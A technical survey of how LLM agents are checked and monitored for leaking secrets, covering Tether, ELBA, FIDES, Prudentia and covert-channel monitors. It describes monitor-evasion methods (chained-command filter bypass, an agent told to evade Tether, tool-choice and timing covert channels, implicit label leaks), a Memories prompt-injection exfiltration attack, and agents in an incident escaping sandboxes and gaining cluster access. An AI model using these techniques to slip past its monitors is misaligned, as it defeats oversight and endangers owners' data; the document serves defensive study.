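| Santra and colleagues | Python source code | ACaM found no path from a secret to a sink | No limit on run length, but some judgements come from an LLM |
| Xavier and colleagues | A workflow graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK | No path through the graph breaks the rule | All paths, but only the steps that the graph shows |
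| *Tether* | A policy, a starting condition and a bad state | The policy never allows the bad state | Any number of actions, of the 11 kinds the policy language covers |
| Moon and Varshney | A framework's code, its action types and a policy | The framework takes no action outside the policy | Any number of actions that go through the verified interface |
| OpenClaw | Separate TLA+ models of the agent | The search found no violation of the stated claim | A finite set of states |
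| Metere | A skill's scripts and manifest, and the agent's dispatch code | The skill uses only declared capabilities | A fixed number of calls for the log search |

A reasonable way to check the coexistence rule is to find the sources and sinks with something like ACaM, then prove that the rule holds for a policy, as *Tether* does. A hand-written state model is still useful at the design stage, when there may be no code to analyse.

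### Making sure the check can fail

When the same person writes the state model and the rule, the check may be unable to fail, which would make it useless. To guard against this, OpenClaw pairs many of its claims with a deliberately broken model, on which the search should find a counterexample. For the limit on waiting requests, the broken model checks the limit and makes the update in separate steps.

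An auditor can do the same with the three-bit agent, using one broken version for each important effect. If reading the key fails to close egress, the search should find a violation after one call. If a reset fails to clear the context, the search should find one after two calls. A single broken version is not enough, because the search would still catch a broken key-reading action even if the state model lacked a label on notes, and this could give the auditor false confidence in the rest of the model.

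Moon and Varshney needed an automated safeguard because LLMs wrote their specifications and proofs. Before accepting a proof, their system removes most of the proof's central assumption and checks that Dafny then rejects the proof. An LLM then inserts a plausible mistake, which Dafny must also reject. All four runs, on two example agents, passed both tests.

One of the accepted specifications nevertheless had a rule that checked nothing. The second example agent retrieved documents, and the template for safety rules had no field for retrieval. When the LLM could see the agent's code while writing the safety property, it left the most similar field empty, so the rule about that field was true in every state. When the system hid the code at that stage, the LLM used that field to represent the retrieval, and the rule had something to check.

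Moon and Varshney also propose testing that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. For the three-bit agent, the equivalent test is whether reading a note can ever taint the context. In the correct version it can, from state (0,1,1). If the developer has forgotten the label, reading a note never taints the context, even though the notes file can contain the key.

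## Enforcing the rule while the agent runs

A proof about a policy covers actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". A coding agent mostly runs shell commands, and the text of a command may not show which of these actions it will perform. For example, `python make_report.py` might read one public file or upload the whole project. The policy therefore protects a secret only if some component determines what each command does and blocks the ones the policy forbids. Security engineers call such a component a *reference monitor*. It checks every action before the action takes effect, and the monitored program can't alter or bypass it.

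The simplest monitor compares the command's text with a list of patterns. Claude Code does this. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a fault, reported in March 2026, in which Claude Code checked only the first part of a chained command against its list of forbidden commands. A better parser would fix that fault, but if the agent may run Python, a Python program could still open a forbidden file without using any forbidden command.

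Watching a command as it runs gives the monitor much better information, but by the time the monitor detects an upload, the data has already left.

### Running a command on trial

Google DeepMind's Tether lets each command run but holds back its effects until the policy approves them. Suppose `make_report.py` reads the company inventory, which is labeled Sensitive, writes `summary.txt`, and posts the summary to GitHub. *Tether* describes the following steps.

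1. Tether places a disposable layer over the file system. The script can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into a scratch directory.
2. A tracing program records the script's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Tether also follows data through pipes and into programs that the script starts.
3. For each process, Tether keeps a list of the files it has read. When the script writes `summary.txt`, Tether treats this as a copy of the inventory, or as a combination of several files if the script has read others too. If the process had read no files, Tether would assume that the text came from the model's context.
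4. When the script contacts GitHub, a proxy on the same machine holds the request. Because the script has read the inventory, Tether counts the request as an upload of the inventory. It checks the policy for the numerical network address as well as the name, so a false name can't hide the real destination.
5. The proxy forwards the request if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. Here it drops the request, because Sensitive data may not go to GitHub.
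6. If the policy has allowed every action by the time the command ends, Tether copies the scratch directory's changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them, including `summary.txt`.

Tether counts printed output as a read of every file on the list, so it ignores the standard system files that every program opens when it starts. Otherwise even a harmless command would produce a long list of reads.

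Tether can discard a file, but it can't recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded. If a script posts a permitted comment and then attempts something forbidden, Tether discards the script's local changes, but the comment stays online. This doesn't break the policy, which allowed the comment based on what the script had read by then, but it could leave a task half done.

Programs that keep running in the background are harder to handle. Tether pauses them when the main command ends, then resumes or stops them according to the policy. Its tracing has ended by then, so a resumed program runs unobserved, and a cautious policy has to forbid background programs. Tether also blocks two fast ways of moving data, shared memory and the Linux interface `io_uring`, because they bypass the system calls it watches. The prototype can decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated services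 in its tests, so a real deployment would need a decrypting proxy like those some credential brokers use.

The guarantee depends on complete tracing, which a proof about the policy can't establish. To test the tracing, the team generated random sequences of file transfers with known correct labels, carried out each transfer with a randomly chosen Linux mechanism, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also instructed an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team fixed gaps such as untracked hard links, which give one file a second name. Anyone who writes their own tracer risks leaving similar gaps. The 0% covers only actions within Tether's scope, because a second model discarded any others before they ran.

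### Results on recorded runs

The main evaluation replayed recordings of agents from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering on simulated live services). In some recordings the agent did only its assigned task, and in the rest it also pursued a harmful goal, which could be a leak or other damage. For comparison, the team ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews each command before it runs.

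| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The 100% applies only to runs that were "in scope". The team first removed recordings that needed services it couldn't simulate or that it couldn't replay to the end. It then kept only runs in which every action happened in the foreground, was visible to the tracer, and belonged to a kind that Tether models. The result therefore shows that the policy and the tracing worked together on attacks they were designed to handle, but not what share of all attacks Tether would stop.

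The selection also puts the LLM monitor at a disadvantage in the comparison, because a model that reads code might recognise attacks that Tether can't. For example, an agent can make a malicious change to code it has permission to edit, which breaks no rule about data flow. *Tether* estimates that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need this sort of judgement. A stricter policy that forbids background programs and database access would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% respectively. The paper doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, so they can't be combined with the 100% into an overall detection rate. They also seem to include harmless runs, in which case the stricter policy would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

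The false-alarm rate of 4.7% is probably optimistic for a new project. The team refined its policy with an LLM's help, testing each draft on benchmark traces until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs. The team also set each task's labels and permitted hosts from the task's description, without using information about the harmful goals. That is fair, but it assumes the owner lists in advance the files and hosts each task needs.

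Tether raised fewer false alarms than the default Auto Mode, but almost all of the difference came from the smaller collection, MonitoringBenchHonest, where Tether wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs and Auto Mode blocked 77. On LinuxArena, Tether wrongly blocked 69 of 1,372 harmless runs and Auto Mode blocked 78, while Auto Mode with Tether's policy blocked only 23. The stronger argument for Tether is that it applied the policy consistently. Given the same written policy, Auto Mode's model sometimes allowed requests to hosts that weren't on the list, and it could reach different verdicts on the same run.

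When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would catch that attack and also block about 47 of the 999 harmless runs.

### Where the false alarms came from

In 50 of the 74 cases, the agent edited a protected system file not mentioned in its task, for instance while installing a package. In another seven, it contacted a host not declared in the task. The team argues that Tether was right to flag these actions and could have asked the user instead of refusing. This is reasonable, since an owner would probably want to know about either kind of action.

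The remaining 17 came from reading files marked Sensitive or Secret, often by accident. An agent looking for a setting might run a recursive search from the top of the file system. The search program opens every file, including a private key, even if it prints only one line from a public file. Tether detects that the program opened the key and then printed something, but it can't determine whether the output contains anything from the key, so it treats the agent as having read the key and blocks what follows.

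A monitor that observes only system calls can't avoid this mistake, but an owner can make it less common by starting searches in the project folder instead of at the top of the file system. Better still, the owner can run the agent under an account without permission to open the key, so the operating system blocks the read and the search continues. Moving credentials to a broker also helps, because a key that isn't on the machine can't taint a search.

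### Checking the agent's program before it runs

Tether has to work out afterwards what an arbitrary program did. The alternative is to make the agent write its programs in a language that can't express a forbidden action. *Language-Based Agent Control* does this with ELBA, a Haskell library.

A Haskell program's type specifies the kind of result it produces and the effects it may have on the outside world. A program whose type is "whole number" can calculate but can't open a file or contact a server. The developer gives ELBA a prompt, a list of functions the agent may use, and the type the agent's program must have. The model writes a program, and the type checker examines it before anything runs. If the program has the wrong type, the model receives the error message and tries again.

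In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that adds a record to the file accepts only values of the type "trusted record", and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create them. The agent can sort and filter the records freely. If it invents a record or uses the ordinary command for writing to a file, the type checker rejects the program.

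Types alone can't enforce a rule about secrets, because nobody knows a file's label until the program opens it. ELBA therefore uses an existing library, LIO, that raises a label as the program reads and checks the label before each output. The types ensure that the program can produce output only through LIO. An agent can start a sub-agent only with the same or tighter restrictions.

This approach suits an agent built from scratch around a small set of operations. It is less suitable for a coding agent that needs git, a compiler and whatever scripts the project contains, because a developer would have to write a typed function for each. A function that runs any shell command would bring back the original problem. Tracing is more practical for ordinary software projects.

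### What enforcement costs in finished work

Most published measurements of how much enforcing the rule hinders agents use the AgentDojo benchmark. The reported percentages often aren't comparable, mainly because the studies treat human approval differently.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that make this explicit. An approval is any occasion on which a person must permit an action that the policy doesn't allow by itself. For any number $k$,

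$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

where TCR stands for task completion rate. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of approvals over all completed tasks. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, completes two without help, one with a single approval and one with three, and fails the last. Then TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60%, TCR@3 is 80%, and the load is 4.

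Earlier studies usually compared a protected agent's TCR@0 with the completion rate of an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. This comparison exaggerates how much protection reduces task completion, because a careful owner wouldn't let an unprotected agent act so freely. GitHub Copilot's chat in Microsoft's code editor, for example, asks before any action that does more than read.

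Policy checks reduced the number of tasks agents completed in tests of FIDES, the Microsoft planner that hides tool results in variables. In results that Costa and colleagues published in 2025, a basic GPT-4o agent with no restrictions completed 84% of tasks, taking a simple average of AgentDojo's four environments. With policy checks, the basic agent completed 42% and FIDES 50%. With the checks off, FIDES was 23.7 percentage points behind the basic agent, a much larger gap than the 6.3% in the paper's summary. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy doesn't let an untrusted file determine a payment.

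CaMeL, another 2025 design, is stricter about planning. It follows the dual-LLM pattern, and its planning model writes the whole program from the user's request before reading any data. Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *Language-Based Agent Control* compares CaMeL with ELBA on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks, using four models from 2026. ELBA completed about twice as many tasks with policies enforced and about 15% more without them. ELBA's developers ran this comparison and wrote a new style of policy for their own system, so some of the difference may come from the policy. Still, an agent that can look at data before choosing its next step plausibly completes more tasks than one that must plan everything in advance.

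The same experiments suggest that AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak to show the benefit of enforcement. All four models resisted all 105 attacks with either system, even with the policies off. The ELBA team therefore simulated the worst case by making sub-agents obey the attacker's text. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without a policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with one.

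Girrens and Wang had a similar difficulty when they tested their agent SPA on AgentDojo's original tasks. With SPA's label checks off, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those four but reduced task completion from 53% to 29%, again mainly because of the trust labels. SPA makes one plan for each request and gives up if the plan fails the check. Letting the agent revise its plan, or letting a person approve exceptions, would presumably save some of the lost tasks.

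Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, shows how much an agent can gain from better planning. It builds on FIDES but tells the model the policies and the label on its context. On OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for a basic agent that asks before every consequential action. On o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73% of tasks with about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 76% with 37. These counts include only approvals on completed tasks, so an agent can lower its count by failing more often, but the two completion rates are close enough that this explains little of the difference.

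| System and model | What the study counted | Comparison | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without approval, averaged over four environments | 84%, basic agent with no restrictions | 50% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | Tasks completed without approval, weighted towards office work | 53%, SPA with label checks off | 29% |
| ELBA, average of four 2026 models | Tasks completed while sub-agents obey an attacker | 73%, ELBA with policies off | 44% |
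| Prudentia, o3-mini | Tasks completed without approval | 24%, basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 59% |

Enforcement looks like a drawback in the first three rows and a benefit in the last, mostly because the agents used for comparison have different amounts of freedom. Owners who currently let an agent act without supervision should expect a loss, while those who approve every action should expect fewer interruptions.

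None of these figures measures how much the coexistence rule itself restricts an agent's work. FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret, and most of SPA's rejections also concerned trust. The effect of the rule depends heavily on how often a task has to read something private and then contact somebody new. An owner can estimate it by replaying a week of the agent's logs against the rule and counting the actions it would block.

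### Splitting a task into phases

Changing the order of the steps is often the best way to preserve useful work. For example, the coding agent can fetch public documentation before it gives up web access and opens a private log. This works when somebody can predict what public material the task will need, which is often hard in debugging because the log may mention an error in a library that the agent hasn't looked up. A local copy of the complete documentation, not just the pages that seem relevant, solves much of this problem, because the agent can look up any page on its own machine without revealing anything to an outsider.

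Some tasks have to read secret data first and send something out afterwards. The sending phase must start with a fresh context and may receive from the reading phase only what a declassification rule permits. Suppose an agent reads customer complaints and publishes a weekly count for each product. The reading phase can return one number per product, ordinary code can check the format, and a separate sending phase can write the announcement from the numbers. This works for small, structured results but not for a personal reply to a complaint, because almost every sentence of the reply depends on what the customer wrote.

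The monitor has to switch the agent between phases, because the model can ignore an instruction not to use the network. Telling the model about the rule is still useful, because otherwise the agent might open a secret file early and lose network access before it has fetched what it needs. Prudentia's results suggest that a model that knows the policy can avoid many such mistakes, but the protection holds even when the model makes them.

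### Starting a fresh session

An agent working through a queue of unrelated jobs should start a new session for each one. For example, a support agent can handle each customer in a separate session, so a private detail from one complaint never appears in the reply to the next customer or restricts it. However, the agent has to reread some material, and it can't notice that ten customers have reported the same fault. If that matters, a separate reading phase can count the faults.

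Files still have to keep their labels from earlier sessions, which is a problem for monitors such as Dogwood that search a log of past events. *Tether* points out that Dogwood's rules look back at most 24 hours by default. If an agent copied the inventory into a report on Monday morning, a rule with that limit would no longer connect the two files on Tuesday afternoon.

### Listing permitted destinations

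A destination list works best when the people and services on it are already allowed to read the data, for example when a support agent replies to a customer about that customer's own complaint. With reader sets, the coexistence rule allows this reply without an exception.

The list is less helpful when a destination has many readers. *Tether* gives the example of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, with a policy that lets the agent upload to GitHub. The agent can upload the harmless report, and it can still upload that file after it has overwritten it with the inventory, because OpenShell checks the destination and keeps no label on the file. Such destinations therefore need a label check as well.

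Such lists seem easy to maintain for well-defined work, since undeclared hosts caused only seven of Tether's 74 false alarms. They work poorly for open-ended research because the agent can't know in advance which sites it will visit. That research should happen in a phase without secrets.

### Asking the user

Approval suits releases that are rare, short enough to read in full, and dependent on something only the user knows, such as whether a colleague may hear about a medical appointment. With o4-mini, Prudentia needs about one approval for every four completed tasks, few enough that a person could plausibly consider each one properly. Users can't be expected to take the same care with a browsing agent that requests approval before every click. In a second test on simulated websites, Kolluri and colleagues found that a basic agent needed between one and four approvals per task on average.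 Prudentia needed none, because it could post a comment or vote for a post without reading what strangers had written.

The wording of the request can also reduce interruptions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues offer this for untrusted data but deliberately not for secrets, because whether sharing private information is appropriate depends on who receives it and why. For secrets, the user should approve each message separately, so a task that sends many private messages needs a destination list or a fixed release rule instead.

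When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to answer, so the monitor should refuse the action, save the proposed message for the morning, and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the refused action.

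## What a passed check does not show

An agent can leak a secret even when its policy has passed every check and its monitor enforces that policy. The agent described in the check may differ slightly from the one that runs. If the two match, the secret may still leave in a form the rule doesn't cover, such as the order of permitted calls.

### When the agent differs from its description

Suppose an auditor proves in March that the coding agent obeys the coexistence rule. In April the developer adds a tool that draws diagrams by sending their text to an online service, and nobody adds the tool to the state model. The proof is still correct for the March version of the agent, but it doesn't cover the version with the new tool.

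A description of the system can also be wrong from the start. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, whose Memories feature keeps information about the user between conversations. A hostile document or website could plant an instruction in Memories that made the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. An auditor would have missed part of this path by listing Memories as a trusted store or by counting only tools as ways to send data out.

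Shared services are easy to misdescribe. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the package service that relayed the agents' requests also had storage the agents could write to, and agents in separate sandboxes used it to communicate. A state model might well have described this service only as a place to download software, omitting that it was also a sink and a shared memory.

Starting labels cause a similar problem because the benchmark policy in *Tether* treats unlisted files as public. If a developer copied Amazon credentials to `notes/aws-old.txt` before the monitor started, the policy would not protect the copy, even though the proofs about the policy would still be valid.

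The usual remedy is to repeat the check whenever the agent changes, but removing a permission doesn't require this. It can only shrink the set of states the agent can reach, so an earlier proof of the coexistence rule still holds. Adding a tool, a host or an exemption requires a new check, and so does a change in what an existing tool does. A tool on somebody else's server can start behaving differently without notice or any change to its description.

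Denying by default helps with new tools, because a tool can't run until somebody describes it. Amazon's policy systems Cedar and Dogwood work this way. Each part of Tether's benchmark policy instead allows any action that no rule matches. Denying by default for data would mean treating every unlisted file as secret, which is safer but would soon taint most agents. A reasonable compromise is to treat only the folders with the project's public source code as public by default. Neither default helps with a sink inside an approved tool, such as the DNS query that `ping` sends.

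A monitor that infers actions from system calls needs its own tests, since Linux offers many ways to copy a file. Tether's random tests might make the same copy with the ordinary `cp` command, a chain of three programs, or a call that moves the data inside the kernel. If the tracer missed one of these, the copy would get too low a label and a later upload would go through. The tests cover only the methods the team thought to include. The adversarial agent that later tried to get around Tether had a final success rate of 0%, which is encouraging, but it had only ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each, so there may still be gaps that a stronger model might find.

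The monitor can also fail at runtime. In Tether's evaluation, a run counted as allowed if the tracer timed out. This hardly affected the results, because the only harmful run that timed out did so after Tether had blocked it. It would matter much more in a real deployment, where an attacker could try to make the tracer time out.

All of this assumes that the monitor stays intact. Tether trusts the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy and the Lean compiler, among other parts, and its threat model excludes attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends assuming that the model may attack such components, much as a kernel has to withstand a hostile program. This seems wise after the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

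### False alarms and missed flows

Even with an accurate description, no checker can work out exactly where data goes in every case. Suppose a script reads the payment key, runs another program, and copies the key to a public file only if that program finishes. To predict whether the key will reach the file, a checker must determine whether the other program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

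Watching the script run helps only partly, because system calls show what it read and wrote but not how the two are related.

A checker therefore has to sometimes miss a real flow, report a false one, or give no answer. A *sound* checker never misses a flow of the kind it tracks, so it has to treat doubtful cases as flows. A looser checker interrupts less work but lets some real flows through.

Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Let $p$ be the share of runs that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that do. The chance that an alarm is real is

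$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether's benchmark rates imply that an alarm has a 2.1% chance of being real. Auto Mode with the same written policy does only slightly better, at 2.5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. *Tether* acknowledges this base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detectors in 2000.

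Even if a monitor flags every flow of secret data, the system can still leak secrets when a tired user approves the alarms out of habit.

More precise tracking reduces false alarms. *Tether* suggests translating database queries into their own kinds of action, so that a monitor could follow individual data through tables. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling parts of the context separately, for example by the website each passage came from. The model still mixes those passages when it writes, so separate labels help most when the system can show that a passage wasn't in the model's input.

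Tuning the policy also helps, but it takes time. According to *Tether*, the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux.

### One run or two

The coexistence rule applies to each run separately, whereas noninterference is defined by comparing runs with different secrets. This difference affects what a monitor can enforce and what a passed check proves.

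Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that the policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run are exactly the *safety properties*, which forbid something bad that a monitor can recognise from what has happened so far. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give "Don't send msg after reading file F" as an enforceable policy, and it is very close to the coexistence rule. A requirement that one value has no correlation with another is among their examples of policies a monitor can't enforce.

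A small example with three agents shows why. Each agent holds a secret bit and sends a single one-bit message. In the table, each run is a pair (secret, message).

| Agent | Possible runs | Does it leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends 0 | (0,0) and (1,0) | No |
| Always sends 1 | (0,1) and (1,1) | No |
| Sends the secret | (0,0) and (1,1) | Yes |

A rule that judges each run separately and accepts both harmless agents must accept all four possible runs. Those include the leaking agent's two runs, so the rule accepts that agent too. The run (1,1) doesn't show whether the agent would also have sent 1 if the secret had been 0.

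*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named the kind of property that can distinguish these agents. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets, and a system has it if the set of all the system's possible runs is one of them. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and no ordinary property is equivalent to it.

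An invariant can still be strong enough to guarantee noninterference. For example, every agent that obeys a rule against sending anything is safe, because an outsider sees no output whatever the secret is. But that rule also forbids an agent that always sends 0, which is just as safe. The coexistence rule is also stricter than it needs to be. An agent that reads a private log and then sends a fixed message at a fixed time breaks the rule without revealing anything.

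The coexistence rule also depends on its assumptions. A model checker can prove that every egress action draws only on data labelled public, because this is visible in a single run. The proof of noninterference also requires that a step with the same public inputs has the same public result, whatever the secrets are. Checking this requires comparing two runs, and the state model just assumes it. For instance, a tool that lists a public folder might also report free disk space. If the disk also holds secret files, that number depends on their size, but the tool's result is still labelled public.

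An auditor can look for such dependencies by running the agent twice, with different keys stored in the same place and everything else the same, including the replies from the web. If the outgoing traffic differs, the key influenced it, unless the model simply answered differently the second time, as model services often do even when the input is the same. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof of explicit secrecy by treating the model as deterministic. A real test would have to fix the model's random choices, or repeat each run many times and compare how often each message appears.

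Two matching runs show only that those two keys made no difference for that task. A hijacked agent might leak a key only when a web page contains a certain phrase. *Hyperproperties* includes a technique for proving some such properties for all runs, but it requires a precise description of the system, and nobody has one for a large language model.

### Labels and refusals that depend on secrets

Labels can leak information even when each one is correct. Suppose Alice's assistant has a public context and can run scripts. A script reads her medical test result and copies it to a scratch file without printing anything. If the result is positive, the script also copies it over `report.txt`, which was public until then. The assistant then tries to upload `report.txt`.

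| Step | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Script finishes | `report.txt` is secret | `report.txt` is public |
| Assistant tries to upload it | The monitor refuses | The monitor allows it |
| What an outsider sees | Nothing | The old report |

The monitor decided correctly in both runs, and no tainted data left the machine. But the outsider can infer the test result from whether the report arrives, and the assistant can infer it from whether the monitor refuses. The assistant's context is still public, so the assistant is allowed to pass the result on.

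A script could do the same with 240 files, one for each bit of the 40-character key from the earlier examples. Tether's published rules seem to allow this, as long as each upload is a separate command. The script's copy to the scratch file matters because when a program reads a file and writes nothing, Tether treats that file as if it had entered the context. *Tether* says that it can't precisely control implicit flows, so the attack doesn't contradict its proofs.

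The standard answer is the *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule, which Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan described in 2009. When a secret has influenced which step a program takes next, the program may not write to anything public. If it tries, the monitor stops the program instead of raising the label. In the example, the monitor would stop the script when it tried to overwrite `report.txt`, so the file would keep its public label whatever the test result was.

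The stop itself depends on the secret. If it ends the whole run, an outsider may learn that the run ended, and when. A program could send the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and trigger the stop when it reaches a secret number. This reveals the number but is slow for large secrets. A 24-bit secret might take almost 17 million messages, and a long key would take too many to be practical.

Agents make the problem worse because they usually continue after a refusal. The model reads the error message and tries something else, so each refusal can reveal another bit. To get the protection Austin and Flanagan intended, the system has to end the run, or at least keep the refusal out of any context that can still reach the outside world.

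The rule also stops harmless programs. A script that reads a private log and then updates a public list of completed jobs would break it, even if the update is always the same. The developer can avoid this by declaring a script's output files before it starts. The monitor then raises the labels of all of them, including those the script never writes to, so the labels no longer depend on the secret. This takes little effort for a routine script but is difficult for one the agent has just written.

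### Information in permitted messages

An agent that is allowed to make outside calls while it holds secrets can leak a key through its choice of tool, just as it can through its choice of documentation pages. If an outsider can observe which of 16 tools the agent uses, each choice carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so 32 calls can carry a 128-bit key. If the outsider can also distinguish eight different delays before each call, each call carries 7 bits, so 19 calls are enough.

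A message whose visible content is harmless can also carry hidden information in its form. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor that tries to limit this leakage. It normalises outgoing text so that the agent controls fewer details, and it can space messages at regular intervals. It also estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and subtracts them from a budget for the destination. The budget refills slowly, and once it is empty, the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages.

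Metere tested the monitor with 15 programs that hide data in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, each paired with a program that tries to recover the data. He measured the mutual information between the hidden data and the recovered data, which is zero when the receiver does no better than chance. The monitor reduced it to zero for 14 of the 15 programs. The other program hides data in the overall brightness of images. The monitor can only limit this channel, because removing all differences in brightness would make the images useless.

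These results are for full enforcement. With the default settings, capacity for text fell by an average of 60.2%, and several methods lost none. The monitor detected the hidden data in every trial but only recorded it, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. An operator who keeps the defaults therefore gets a partial defence and a log of what got through.

The evaluation shows that the monitor works against the methods Metere chose, but not that it would stop every other method. He tested his own company's product, and an attacker who has studied it could look for a method that isn't on his list. The list also leaves out the choice of tool as a method. An optional step has another language model rephrase the text, which should remove a wider range of hidden signals, but the benchmark doesn't cover this step. That model's provider must be allowed to read the message, and if the model is unavailable,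 the text goes out unchanged.

Metere's budget for each destination can still let a whole secret leak across several destinations. Suppose each budget holds 10 bits and refills at one bit an hour. In a day, at most 34 bits can reach one destination, which leaves 94 bits of a 128-bit key, far too many to guess. But an attacker who controls four permitted destinations could collect 136 bits, enough for the whole key. The system therefore also needs a budget for each secret, shared by all destinations.

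Replacing keys regularly makes a slow leak less useful, because the attacker has to start again with each new key. It doesn't protect a one-bit diagnosis, because nobody can replace a diagnosis and an agent can reveal that bit by staying silent, whatever the budget.

Counting the choice of tool against the same budget would be very restrictive, because at 4 bits a call, 34 bits allow only eight calls a day. For most agents it would be more practical to fix the order and timing of outside calls before the agent reads the secret. If the task makes this impossible, the owner has to accept that the agent could leak a key through its permitted calls.

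### Harm that breaks no flow rule

An agent can do serious damage without moving a secret. A coding agent with permission to edit the login page could weaken the password check. The edit involves only public code, so the coexistence rule would not stop it. Someone might later use the weakness to steal the customer records the rule was meant to protect.

The Tether team estimates that 28.2% and 22.1% of the runs in its two benchmarks need a monitor that understands content. These shares depend on which attacks the benchmark designers included, so they don't predict how common such harm is in practice. They do show that a flow monitor alone would miss a large part of what the designers chose to test.

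Some privacy harms involve no labelled secret. An agent might combine a person's public posts, race results and appointment times and correctly infer that she is pregnant. Every source is public, so the conclusion is labelled public. Taint tracking protects information that comes from a secret source, so it misses information that becomes sensitive only when the agent combines public sources.

Owners state their wishes in ordinary language, but a monitor can only enforce a formal policy. An instruction such as "don't share anything sensitive" first has to be translated into a list of labels, hosts and permitted actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliable translation as an open question, because a program can't check with certainty that the policy means the same as the instruction. Even with a proof that the agent obeys the policy, the owner still has to judge whether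 the policy is right.

One response is to have a person or another model review the content. *Tether* suggests using a language model to identify such actions and passing its answers to the formal monitor. The result is then only as reliable as the model's judgement. A reviewer can also miss attacks that a flow monitor would detect. In *Tether*'s comparison, Auto Mode failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts because the command that started a script didn't show what the script would do.

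The two kinds of monitor therefore work best together. The flow monitor can block a forbidden upload even if the script looks innocent, and the reviewer can flag a change to a password check even if it breaks no rule. Getting past both is harder, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that attackers have defeated combinations of a model and a guard by preparing a separate attack for each. A person should read the actual change to login code, payments or the monitor's own configuration before it takes effect.

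### What to ask for beside a passed check

An auditor who receives a passed check should also ask to see:

- the versions of the agent, tools and policy that it covers, and the changes that trigger a new one
- the list of sources and sinks, including shared services, and the default treatment of anything that isn't on it
- tests of the monitor, with the gaps they found and what happens when the monitor crashes or times out
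- the number of false alarms in the owner's own logs, and how often users approved the blocked actions
- the results of paired runs with different secrets, including how the agent behaves after a refusal
- an estimate of how many bits of each secret could leave through permitted calls before the owner replaces it
- the name of whoever reviews changes that no flow rule can judge.
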